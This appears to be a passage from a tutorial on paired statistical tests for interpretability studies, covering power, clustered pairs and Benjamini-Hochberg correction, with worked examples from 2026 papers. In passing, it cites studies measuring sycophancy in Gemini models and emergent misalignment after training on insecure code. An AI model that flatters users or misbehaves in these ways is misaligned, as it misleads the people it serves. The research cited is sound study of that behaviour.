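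Changing −2 to −20 brings the average close to zero and affects the sign-flip test as much as the t-test. The sign-flip test doesn't assume normality, but it still uses the average. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* warns that permutation tests are sensitive to outliers too, although researchers sometimes choose them to deal with outliers. The change affects the Wilcoxon test less because −20 only takes the highest rank, and it doesn't affect the sign test at all.

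The Wilcoxon test is not always the better choice for a metric with heavy tails. If the claim is about average attribution, a sentence with a change of −20 counts toward the result. The researcher should check that sentence, since the change may come from a mistake in matching words across the pair. If the value is real, the mean and the median together describe the data better than either alone. With a few hundred pairs and moderate tails, the t-test is usually accurate, because averages of many differences are close to normally distributed even when the differences are not.

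### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap is useful for statistics that have no simple formula for a standard error, such as the median change or the ratio of two averages. The researcher draws n pairs at random from the n in the data, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Recomputing the statistic on thousands of such samples shows how much it varies. Each draw must take a whole pair, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

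*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives attribution methods from game theory, uses a paired bootstrap to compare methods on 565 images. The test takes the difference between two methods' scores on each image, resamples the images 10,000 times, shifts the resampled average differences to centre on zero, and counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed average difference. On one metric, the share of attribution that falls inside the object's outline, the paper's best method scored 0.711 and the best existing method scored 0.644, a difference that was significant after correction. The paper pairs two methods on the same image, but the same calculation works for an image before and after an edit.

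On the eight invented differences, this procedure gives a p-value of about 0.003, a tenth of the t-test's. The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population, which slightly understates the spread, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only eight pairs. Neither problem matters much with 565 images, but the t-test or the sign-flip test is safer with fewer than a few dozen pairs.

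### Choosing the test in advance

The five tests give p-values from 0.003 to 0.125 on the same eight differences. A researcher who ran all five and then chose one could report either a strong result or none.

*Big little lies*, a simulation study of p-hacking, applied seven tests to data with no real effect: an ordinary t-test, a version for unequal variances, a Wilcoxon test and four versions of a test that trims extreme values. Counting a study as positive if any of them was significant raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 7.5%. The simulation used two independent groups and normal data. According to the paper, the increase should be larger for data that are not normal, as attributions often aren't.

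Trying out transformations did more harm, raising false positives above 25% when the simulated researcher could take logarithms, reciprocals or square roots in a regression. Taking logarithms is a tempting way to handle heavy tails, so researchers should decide whether to do it before seeing the results. Larger samples gave little or no protection in either simulation.

It is better to name one main test in advance and report any others as checks. Textbooks often recommend choosing a test after checking the data for normality, but this makes the choice of analysis depend on the data. For a claim about the average change, with a few hundred pairs, either the t-test or the sign-flip test is a sensible default. If they disagree sharply, the reason is probably a few extreme pairs.

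### Effect size and power

The standardised effect size d_z is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For the invented data it is 3/3.12, or 0.96. It equals t/√n, so a reader can calculate it from any paper that reports t and the number of pairs. As *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* explains, t tends to grow with sample size, while d_z does not. A tiny p-value can therefore come from a large effect or a large number of pairs.

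Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true average must lie about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed for 80% of studies to exceed it. The true average is d_z√n standard errors from zero, so the number of pairs needed is about (2.8/d_z)², plus one or two because the standard deviation is estimated.

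Detecting an effect of d_z = 0.2 requires about 200 pairs. For d_z = 0.4, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives 52, so halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of pairs required.

At the other extreme, a template can easily supply 10,000 pairs. An effect of d_z = 0.03 then gives t = 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 and a p-value of about 0.003. If the differences varied as much as in the invented data, the average change would be 0.09 percentage points. Few researchers would call that a change in how the model processes passives, but if a paper reported only the p-value, it would look like stronger evidence than the invented data, where the average change was 3 points.

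In small samples, by contrast, only large observed effects reach significance. With eight pairs, the observed d_z must exceed 0.84 in size. If the true value were 0.2, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least fourfold. *How Many Participants* therefore warns against estimating effect sizes from small pilot studies. Its toy example, which uses ten people's reaction times, has a d_z of 0.96, which it calls uncommonly large and typical of textbook data.

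*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) based its sample size of 55 pairs per model on a pilot effect of 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309 (d_z = 0.39). It notes that the calculation assumes normal, independent differences. It is safer to plan from the smallest effect that would matter to the question.

A non-significant result does not show that an edit has no effect. In one comparison, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* found an effect of 27.6 percentage points, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 34.9 points. It concludes that the comparison could neither show nor rule out an effect of that size.

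To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to set limits in advance and test whether the effect lies between them, using two one-sided tests, one against each limit. *How Many Participants* calculates that about 215 pairs are needed when the limits for d_z are −0.2 and 0.2.

If an attribution method uses random sampling, averaging several runs on each input should also increase power, as adding pairs does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar example for language models whose answers vary from run to run. Taking ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. If a method gives the same scores every time, all the spread comes from differences between the pairs, and only more pairs will help.

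A high d_z can also reflect a strong correlation within pairs more than a large change. If the percentages had a standard deviation of 10 points across sentences, the average change of 3 points would be only 0.3 standard deviations. For comparisons between studies, Lakens generally recommends an effect size that divides by the standard deviation of the measurements instead of the differences. A paper should also give the average change in the metric's own units, such as 3 percentage points, so readers can interpret it without conversion.

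### Average change and consistent change

Papers often say that an edit "reliably" changes a metric when their test shows only that the average moved. Suppose that, out of 100 sentences, the metric stays the same for 90 and rises by 30 points for 10. The average change is 3 points, t is 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.001, even though the edit has no effect on most sentences. The interesting question is what the 10 affected sentences have in common.

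The confidence interval doesn't show this either, because it describes the average. For the eight invented sentences, the interval for the average is 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the differences are normal, the 95% range for one new sentence is −4.8 to 10.8 points. The data are therefore reasonable evidence that the average rises, but a new sentence could show a rise or a fall.

The simplest remedy is to report how many pairs moved in each direction, along with the standard deviation or, better, a plot of all the differences. In the invented data, six sentences moved up, one moved down and one stayed the same. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports its comparisons of attribution methods similarly, giving the average difference, the number of tasks on which its method won and the Wilcoxon p-value. The method gained an average of 0.74 over one existing method, winning on 12 of 12 tasks (p < 0.001),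 and 0.28 over a variant of itself, winning on 8 of 12 (p = 0.233). For a comparison with only three tasks, the paper lists three wins and no p-value, which is sensible because three pairs can't give a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.25.

If the differences are normally distributed, d_z predicts the share of pairs that move in the direction of the average. A d_z of 0.4 corresponds to about two thirds of pairs, 0.2 to 58%, and 0.03 to 51%. For the invented data, the predicted share is 83%, but the actual share is six out of eight, or 75%. The prediction can be much further off when the differences have heavy tails or many zeros, so it is better to count the pairs directly.

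## Counting how many independent pairs there are

All the paired tests assume that the differences are independent. If 200 pairs carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, the standard error is too small and the p-value too low, whichever test the researcher uses. To count the independent pairs, the researcher has to know what varies by chance in the study.

### Where the randomness comes from

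For a fixed model and sentence, a gradient-based attribution is the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The chance variation in the test comes from the choice of sentences, since another researcher studying the same edit would pick different ones and get a somewhat different average. The p-value accounts for only this variation.

Rerunning the model therefore adds no information, but it lowers the p-value if the researcher counts every run. The eight invented sentences in the previous section gave t = 2.72 and p = 0.030. Running the model on them four times produces the same eight differences each time, and a t-test on all 32 numbers gives t = 5.73 and p ≈ 0.000003.

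Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, avoid this mistake in a test of language models' cultural values. They ran most of their models 30 times on each of 225 short scenarios at temperature 0, where a model's answers hardly vary. They then reduced the 30 answers to one proportion per scenario. Counting every answer would have raised n from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30).

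The unit of analysis is what counts as one independent observation. One way to find it is to ask what a repeat of the study would sample anew. If the repeat would use sentences from new templates, the unit is the template, and counting anything smaller as independent is pseudoreplication.

Researchers can easily overcount independent pairs. Counting tokens turns 200 sentences of 15 tokens each into 3,000 observations, and measuring a metric in 32 layers turns them into 6,400. Testing five models trained from different random seeds on the same 200 pairs produces 1,000 results, but the sample is still five models and 200 pairs.

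### The design effect

Templates such as "The [noun] praised the [noun]" are an easy way to produce pairs. Sentences from one template share a verb and a structure, so an edit tends to affect them in similar ways. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between templates. At 0, differences from the same template are no more alike than differences from different templates, and at 1, all differences within a template are identical.

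Suppose each template supplies m pairs and the differences have variance σ². In the sum of one template's differences, each difference contributes σ² to the variance, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered combinations of two differences contributes ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the template's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent pairs, the variance would be σ²/m. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the effective sample size.

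In an invented example, 10 templates each produce 20 active–passive pairs, and ρ = 0.2. The noun's share of attribution rises by 2.83 percentage points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. A t-test that treats all 200 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.71, t = 4.0 and p ≈ 0.0001. But the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √4.8, to 1.55, and lowers t to 1.83.

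The degrees of freedom also fall, because they now depend on the number of templates. Ten templates give 9 degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval widens from [1.4, 4.2] to [−0.7, 6.3] points.

Adding sentences to the same templates hardly helps, as the table shows for ρ = 0.2.

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
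|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 4.8 | 42 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 40.8 | 49 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.2 | 167 |

Ten templates are equivalent to at most 10/0.2 = 50 independent pairs, however many pairs they generate. Spreading the original 200 pairs over 20 templates would give t = 2.39 and a p-value of about 0.03 for the same average change.

Comparing several paraphrases with one original also creates clusters, because the differences share the original's score. A low original score raises all of them. Suppose the scores of the original and its paraphrases are independent and have equal variance. Half the variance of each difference then comes from the original, so ρ is 0.5. Five paraphrases therefore count as about 1.7 independent pairs, and the count stays below two however many paraphrases are added.

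Even a low correlation matters when clusters are large. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The responses came from the same 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, and the correlation within prompts was only 0.171. That gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. Keough estimates that the paper's confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

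Keough's main comparison between generations of the model, however, remained significant in a test at the level of the prompt, with a p-value still far below 0.001. The test statistic was 243, compared with 294 for the test that treated all responses as independent. Every generation answered the same prompts, so differences between the prompts largely cancelled, as they do in any paired comparison.

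For the same reason, a paired study has to calculate ρ from the differences, not from the metric itself. Any correlation left in the differences arises because the edit affects some templates more than others.

### Attention heads and training runs

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, shows how much the choice of unit can matter inside a model. Bayram compared retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from earlier in a text, with other heads on a measure based on the size of their weights. In LLaMA-2, the retrieval heads scored 0.47 standard deviations higher, and a t-test that treated the model's 1,024 heads as independent gave p = 0.000007.

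Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so Bayram also ran a permutation test that shuffled the "retrieval" labels only within layers. The p-value rose to 0.43. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, differences of about the same size (in opposite directions) remained significant.

Shuffling within layers accounts for correlated heads and also controls for differences between layers. If the retrieval heads are in layers where all the weights are large, every shuffle preserves that advantage, so the test detects only differences between heads in the same layer. The LLaMA-2 result therefore suggests that the higher scores mostly reflect which layers the retrieval heads are in.

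The p-value for LLaMA-3.1 was 0.9998, so almost every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels did. If the labels made no difference within layers, this would be as unusual as a p-value of 0.0002. Bayram counts it as a null result, but the retrieval heads in this model probably score lower than their neighbours in the same layer. The negative correlation after controlling for layer (−0.15) also suggests this. Subtracting each layer's average before the test would have centred the shuffled differences on zero and made the effect visible.

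Repeated training runs can also inflate n. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) compared two penalties in a score that decides which version of an image classifier to keep. The study had nine combinations of dataset and difficulty, five training runs for each, and two ways of selecting a version from each run, giving 90 pairs. A Wilcoxon test on these pairs gave p = 0.017, or 0.034 after correction, for both scoring rules.

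Ahmadian reports this result only as a warning. The two selection methods used the same training run, and all ten pairs within a combination shared a dataset and a difficulty level. Averaging the pairs to one difference per combination, and leaving out a combination added later, gave p-values of 0.50 for one scoring rule and 0.125 for the other. The average difference hardly changed. For the first rule, it was 0.0031 across the pairs and 0.0036 across the eight combinations.

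However, the second analysis could not have reached significance. The Wilcoxon test drops zero differences, which left only three of the eight combinations under the first rule and five under the second. The lowest possible p-values were therefore 0.25 and 0.0625. The study provides little evidence either way about the penalty, even though the analysis of 90 pairs appeared to provide some.

Training runs can be valid replicates for some questions. The five runs were independent of each other, so they would be the right unit for testing whether retraining on one particular dataset gives the same result.

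### Averaging, clustered errors and mixed models

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each cluster and run the test on the averages. This works well when the clusters are about the same size and their pairs all measure the same thing. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) changed one instruction at a time when asking a model to describe images. Each change gave four pairs for each of 100 images. They averaged the differences for each image and ran a t-test with 99 degrees of freedom, instead of the 399 that 400 separate pairs would have given.

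In the invented example, the 10 template averages have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the standard error is 4.9/√10 = 1.55 and t is again 1.83. Averaging gives the same answer as the design effect and doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

Averaging also raises the standardised effect size, d_z, from 0.28 across the 200 pairs to 0.58 across the 10 averages, because it removes much of the variation between sentences. A paper should therefore report which unit it used for d_z, as Nishida and Ishiguro do. When clusters differ in size, averaging gives a template with two pairs as much weight as one with a hundred, which can change the estimate itself.

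Cluster-robust standard errors use every pair at its original weight. For a simple average, the calculation adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster. It then squares these totals, sums them, takes the square root and divides by the number of pairs. Deviations with the same sign within a cluster produce large totals and so a larger standard error. This method suits clusters of unequal size and regressions with other variables, provided there are many clusters.

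In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's stance shifted when they changed loaded political terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", or the premise of a question. Ten models, two answer formats and two kinds of edit gave 40 paired t-tests, each on 23 combinations of topic and country. All 40 were significant. But a model may react similarly to immigration questions about Britain and Australia, so the researchers repeated the analysis with standard errors clustered by topic. Two results lost significance, with p-values rising from 0.017 to 0.102 and from 0.022 to 0.164.

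The effect of clustering varied a lot between the models. Clustering raised the standard error from about 0.14 to 0.22 for one of the two results that failed, which came from the model Command A. For the same kind of edit and answer format in GPT-6 Luna, the standard error stayed at about 0.07. A researcher therefore can't borrow a design effect from another model or metric.

Some data cluster in two ways. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined 2,700 invented user profiles with 116 survey questions, so each answer shared its profile with some answers and its question with others. Clustering by both profile and question widened the standard errors by a median factor of 2.8, and 28 of 176 estimates lost significance. An attribution study has the same structure if it puts every name into every template.

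For medians, ratios or heavy-tailed metrics, a researcher can apply the bootstrap or the sign-flip test to whole clusters. The bootstrap then draws templates, each with all its pairs, and the sign-flip test reverses the signs of all the differences from a template together. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) applied a sign-flip test to a gradient-based measurement to study why training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. For each of 75 prompt clusters, Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would push the model towards a misaligned answer, then subtracted the same quantity for code presented as teaching material. The difference was positive in 69% of the clusters, and the p-value was about 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 random sign flips can give.

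Mixed models estimate the variation at each level directly. For pair j from template i, a simple version is

d_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij,

where μ is the average change, a_i is the template's deviation from it and e_ij is the remaining variation between sentences. In the invented example, a has a variance of 20 and e a variance of 80, so ρ = 20/100 = 0.2. A mixed model is useful when templates cross with other groupings, such as names or verbs, or when the researcher wants to know where the variation lies. It relies on more assumptions than averaging, usually including normally distributed template effects.

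### When there are few clusters

None of these methods compensates for having too few templates. The basic cluster-robust formula underestimates the standard error when there are few clusters, and some software then compares the resulting test statistic with a normal distribution, which ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread. In the invented example, the two errors together would give a p-value of about 0.054 instead of 0.10. Didenko and colleagues, citing Cameron and Miller, say cluster-robust errors need at least about 50 clusters. They warn that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level can produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

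Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had only ten topics, and their clustered p-values match those from a normal distribution. Under a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, the weakest surviving result would have a p-value of about 0.036 instead of 0.014. The count of 38 significant results would therefore stay the same, though several would look less secure.

The bootstrap also becomes unreliable with so few clusters to draw from. For one scoring rule in Ahmadian's study, the bootstrap interval based on eight combinations excluded zero while the t interval included it. Ahmadian rightly treats this disagreement as a sign that the bootstrap is unstable.

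A sign-flip test on whole templates doesn't require estimating a standard error, but ten templates allow only 1,024 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't go below about 0.002. That may be too high to remain significant after correction. A mixed model may estimate the variance between templates as zero because there are too few of them, and it then treats all the pairs as independent.

With about ten clusters, a t-test on the cluster averages is usually the safest choice. Writing more templates before running the study is better still, even if each supplies only two or three pairs.

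### Which population the result describes

However, a researcher may reasonably care only about the ten templates in the study, perhaps because they come from a benchmark that others also use. A repeat of the study would then draw new sentences from the same templates, so variation between templates would not count as chance. In the invented example, the standard error would be √(80/200) = 0.63, and t would be about 4.5.

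Both results are correct, but they apply to different claims. The attribution on the noun almost certainly rises on average across these ten templates, though the evidence that it rises across templates in general is weak. Didenko and colleagues, citing Abadie and colleagues, likewise say that whether to cluster depends on how the study sampled its data and assigned the treatment, not just on whether the observations are correlated. Most papers make the broader claim, about passive sentences or negation in general, so they need the clustered test.

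Even the clustered test treats the templates as a random sample, which they seldom are. Researchers tend to write templates that are short, simple sentences with common verbs. Extending the result to newspaper text or legal documents requires judging how similar their sentences are to the templates, which the p-value doesn't measure.

A study with a single template can't estimate how much results vary between templates, so its p-value applies only to other words in that template. In the invented example, the average change in individual templates varies around 2.83 points with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. If these averages are normally distributed, about a quarter of them are negative. A researcher who happened to choose one of those templates and generated thousands of sentences from it could get a tiny p-value for a fall in attribution.

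The same applies to models. Nadaf's low p-value shows that the result holds across prompts like the 75 in the study, but all the measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and the comparison uses one set of insecure code. Nadaf states the single-model limit in the abstract. Nishida and Ishiguro note that their intervals cover variation between images but not between training runs, because they trained most of their models only once.

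Two models are enough to show that retrieval heads do not differ from other heads in the same way in every model, because Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 gave opposite results. But Bayram acknowledges that four models are not enough to determine whether architecture, training data or tokenizer explains the difference between the two.

For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis has to be the model, so a study of 12 models has 12 observations, however many sentences it uses. Even those are not fully independent, because models often share training data and architecture. Reporting each model's result separately, along with how many models changed in each direction, is usually more informative. For example, the drop in connectivity that Noël found for English passives in Phi-3-mini could support a claim about similar English sentences in that model, but not one about passives in language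 models generally.

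## Correcting for many tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Paired studies often run far more than 20 tests, because researchers can test every metric in every layer on the same pairs.

### Two error rates

A correction applies to a family of tests, the set of tests that the researcher corrects together. Older methods limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family. The BH procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, or FDR. If R is the number of significant results and V is the number of those that are false positives, the FDR is

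E[V / max(R, 1)],

where E means the average over many repeats of the study. Taking the larger of R and 1 avoids dividing by zero, so a study with no significant results counts as having no false ones.

If every null hypothesis is true, every significant result is a false positive, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, the false discovery rate can be lower. For example, one false positive among 40 significant results counts as a full error toward the family-wise rate but only as 2.5% toward the false discovery rate.

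### The procedure

For m tests and a target FDR of q, the BH procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the threshold kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant.

Suppose a researcher tests whether the passive voice affects each of ten metrics and gets the p-values below, which are invented. The table compares BH at 5% with the Holm procedure, which limits the family-wise error rate.

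| p-value | BH threshold | BH adjusted p-value | Holm threshold | Holm adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0056 | 0.036 |
| 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0475 | 0.0063 | 0.128 |
| 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0475 | 0.0071 | 0.133 |
| 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.144 |
| 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.0100 | 0.195 |
| 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.086 | 0.0125 | 0.240 |
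| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.0167 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.90 |

Without correction, six results are significant. BH keeps five, because 0.024 is the largest p-value at or below its threshold. One of the five, 0.016, is above its own threshold of 0.015, but step 4 keeps every p-value smaller than 0.024.

With m tests and a cutoff of t, chance alone should produce at most about mt false positives, so mt divided by the number of results below the cutoff estimates the share that are false. Three results fall below a cutoff of 0.016, which gives an estimate of 0.16/3, or 5.3%, slightly too high. Raising the cutoff to 0.024 allows more false positives, but five results now fall below it, so the estimate drops to 0.24/5, or 4.8%. BH chooses the longest list for which this estimate is no more than q.

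The adjusted p-value is the smallest FDR level at which a result would remain significant after correction. For BH, the researcher multiplies the k-th smallest of the m p-values by m/k, then uses the lowest product from further down the list if that is smaller. For 0.016 the product is 0.053, but the next result's product is 0.0475, so both get an adjusted p-value of 0.0475. This does not mean that either result has a 4.75% chance of being false, because the FDR is an average over the whole list, and results close to the cutoff are more likely to be false than those at the top.

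The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005 and keeps two. Holm starts with the same threshold, then divides 0.05 by 9, 8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails. That p-value is 0.016 here, so Holm also keeps two. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that BH has the same threshold as Bonferroni and Holm for the smallest p-value but much larger ones for the rest.

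Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, the first of these in the sorted list has a Holm threshold of at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their m₀ p-values to fall below 0.05/m₀, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and Holm sometimes finds more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for tests.

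### Why the guarantee holds

When the p-values are independent, BH keeps the FDR at or below (m₀/m)q. To see why, take one true null hypothesis, replace its p-value with zero, and run BH again. Let R* be the number of significant results in this second run.

The original p-value was significant exactly when it was at or below R*q/m. In that case, both runs give the same number of significant results, because lowering a p-value that is already below the cutoff to zero does not change how many p-values lie below that cutoff or any higher one.

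R* depends only on the other p-values, so it is independent of the one in question. The p-value of a true null hypothesis falls below any number t with probability t (or less, for a conservative test), so this p-value is significant with probability R*q/m. If it is significant, it makes up 1/R* of the list. Its expected contribution to the false share is (R*q/m) × (1/R*) = q/m. Adding the contributions of all m₀ true null hypotheses gives an expected false share of (m₀/m)q.

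If half the null hypotheses are true, BH at 5% has an actual FDR of at most 2.5%. Some later methods estimate m₀/m, the fraction of null hypotheses that are true, from the data and loosen the thresholds to match. This finds more effects but adds another quantity to estimate.

### Tests that are bound to succeed

BH thresholds depend on how many other results are significant, so a researcher can make a weak result pass by adding tests with strong ones. Some tests in a paired study are certain to be significant. For example, the word "was" has no attribution in an active sentence that doesn't contain it, so its share can only rise when the sentence becomes passive. When an edit swaps one word for another, a test of attribution on the replaced word is almost as certain to be significant, and so is a test of any distance against zero.

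If the researcher adds ten such tests to the ten in the table, the new tests take the first ten places in the list of 20, and the result with p = 0.039 moves from 6th to 16th. Its threshold rises from 0.030 to 16 × 0.05/20 = 0.040, so it becomes significant even though nothing about that metric has changed.

The procedure is working as designed. At the same false discovery rate, a longer list of real effects allows more false positives. But readers are unlikely to care about the attribution on "was", and all the false positives are among the other results, which they do care about.

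The difference can be large. If none of the original ten metrics responds to the edit and the tests are independent, the FDR for all 20 tests is 2.5%. But the chance that at least one of the ten is significant is 24%, compared with 5% if the researcher had corrected them alone. Any significant result among the ten is false, so their FDR is also 24%.

Holm's procedure doesn't have this problem. After it accepts the ten sure results, its next threshold is 0.05/10, the same as its first threshold for the original list, so it still keeps only the p-values 0.001 and 0.004 from that list.

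The same reasoning applies to any subset that a researcher picks from a corrected list. A researcher might report 60 significant attention heads and then discuss only the six that fit an explanation about grammar. BH limits the expected share of false discoveries among the 60, but not among those six. If the claim is about heads in the middle layers, the researcher should choose those layers in advance and correct the tests on their heads as a family.

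Leaving out nonsignificant tests is just as harmful. Dropping the p-values of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80 from the table reduces m to 7 and raises the sixth threshold to 0.043, so 0.039 passes again. The family has to include every test that could have supported the claim, even those the paper doesn't report.

### Correlated tests

The proof requires independent p-values, but the metrics in a paired study all come from the same sentences. If the sample happens to contain sentences that raise a metric in layer 10, they will probably raise it in layer 11 too. This dependence is separate from the problem of clustered pairs, which can make even a single p-value wrong.

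BH also controls the false discovery rate under a type of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Roughly, a higher p-value for any true null hypothesis must not tend to come with lower p-values in the other tests. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics satisfy this if no true null hypothesis's statistic is negatively correlated with any other test's statistic.

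Most paired tests are two-sided, and *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing* (2023) explains that the usual tools for proving PRDS fail for two-sided tests. Suppose an edit raises a metric in layer 11 but not in layer 10, and the two test statistics are positively correlated. The p-values still need not move together, because a small p-value in layer 10 could come equally from a large positive t, which would tend to accompany stronger evidence in layer 11, or from a large negative t, which would tend to accompany weaker evidence there.

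Statisticians long conjectured that BH controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests with any correlations, partly because simulations supported it. In July 2026, Dobriban disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026). Dobriban's counterexample exceeds the target only slightly, with an FDR above 1.04% at a target of 1%, according to *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026), which constructs further counterexamples.

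*Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (November 2026) proves that for one- and two-sided normal tests, the FDR is at most a constant times q log(1/q), whatever the correlations. A researcher can therefore make the FDR as small as needed by lowering q. With a few hundred pairs, t statistics are close enough to normal for these results to be a useful guide. The results give no reason to abandon BH for correlated layers, although "controls the FDR at 5%" is now slightly too strong a claim for two-sided tests.

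Shares of attribution create negative correlations, because one share can rise only if others fall. With five shares that vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is −0.25. For one-sided tests, examples from the 1990s showed that negative correlations can push BH's false discovery rate above its target. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves the first general bounds for this case, and *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) gives a condition under which a corrected version of BH works. The condition is that, for any group of true null hypotheses, the chance that all their p-values fall below a cutoff is no higher than it would be if they were independent. Negative correlation within each pair of tests is not enough to ensure this. Testing only the one or two shares that matter to the question is simpler.

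The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. In the worst case, the FDR of BH is q multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which grows roughly as log m, so this procedure divides the BH thresholds by that sum. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, and only the p-value of 0.001 in the table remains significant. For 144 tests the sum is about 5.6. The stricter thresholds greatly reduce power to protect against patterns of dependence that a paired study is unlikely to produce.

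In practice, correlated tests make the share of false results vary widely from study to study, even when the average is controlled. Suppose an edit has unmistakable effects on eight metrics, each tested once, and no effect on a ninth, tested in 32 layers. BH at 5% then has an FDR of 32/40 × 5%, or 4%.

If the 32 layers give independent p-values, about 30% of such studies will contain a false positive, usually only one. If the layers are so similar that they all give the same p-value, 95% of studies will contain no false positives. In the remaining 5%, all 32 layers will be significant and 80% of the reported results will be false. The FDR is 4% in both cases.

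Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) warn biologists about BH results from strongly correlated data in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. In interpretability, a run of adjacent significant layers may be closer to one result repeated many times than to strong confirmation. Averaging the metric over a block of layers chosen in advance and testing that average once avoids the problem.

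### Choosing the family

No formula determines which tests belong in the same family. A reasonable rule is to group the tests that support the same claim before seeing the p-values. Treating each test as its own family amounts to no correction, while putting every test in a paper into one family makes the evidence for one claim depend on tests of unrelated claims.

If a study with 144 tests makes a separate claim about each of three edits, it makes sense to correct the tests in three families of 48, because strong results for negation then can't loosen the significance threshold for the passive. But each family has its own chance of error. If no edit has any effect and the families are independent, the chance that at least one family produces a false positive is 14%.

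Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, group their tests by claim. They measured whether a model given only a question behaves more like one told to reason step by step or one told to answer immediately. They ran 16 tests, one for each combination of two versions of a small Qwen model, two software systems and four sets of questions. Eight were controls, with questions too simple to need several steps of reasoning.

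Seven of the 16 results were significant before correction, and the same six remained significant under both Holm and BH. The seventh was a control, one model's score on simple arithmetic. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461 under Holm and 0.105 under BH.

It helps the paper that this result is no longer significant after correction, because a positive score on a control suggests that the measure responds to something other than reasoning. Correction can hide such problems, so the uncorrected p-values of controls are worth checking too. Singh and colleagues give a better reason to discount this result, which is that the score was much lower and far from significant on the second software system. They also say that a non-significant result does not show that a control's true score is zero.

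Under BH, strong results can lower the adjusted p-values of weaker ones in the same family, as the control shows. If the eight controls had been a separate family, this control's adjusted p-value would have been about 0.27. The six strong results in the larger family lowered it to 0.105.

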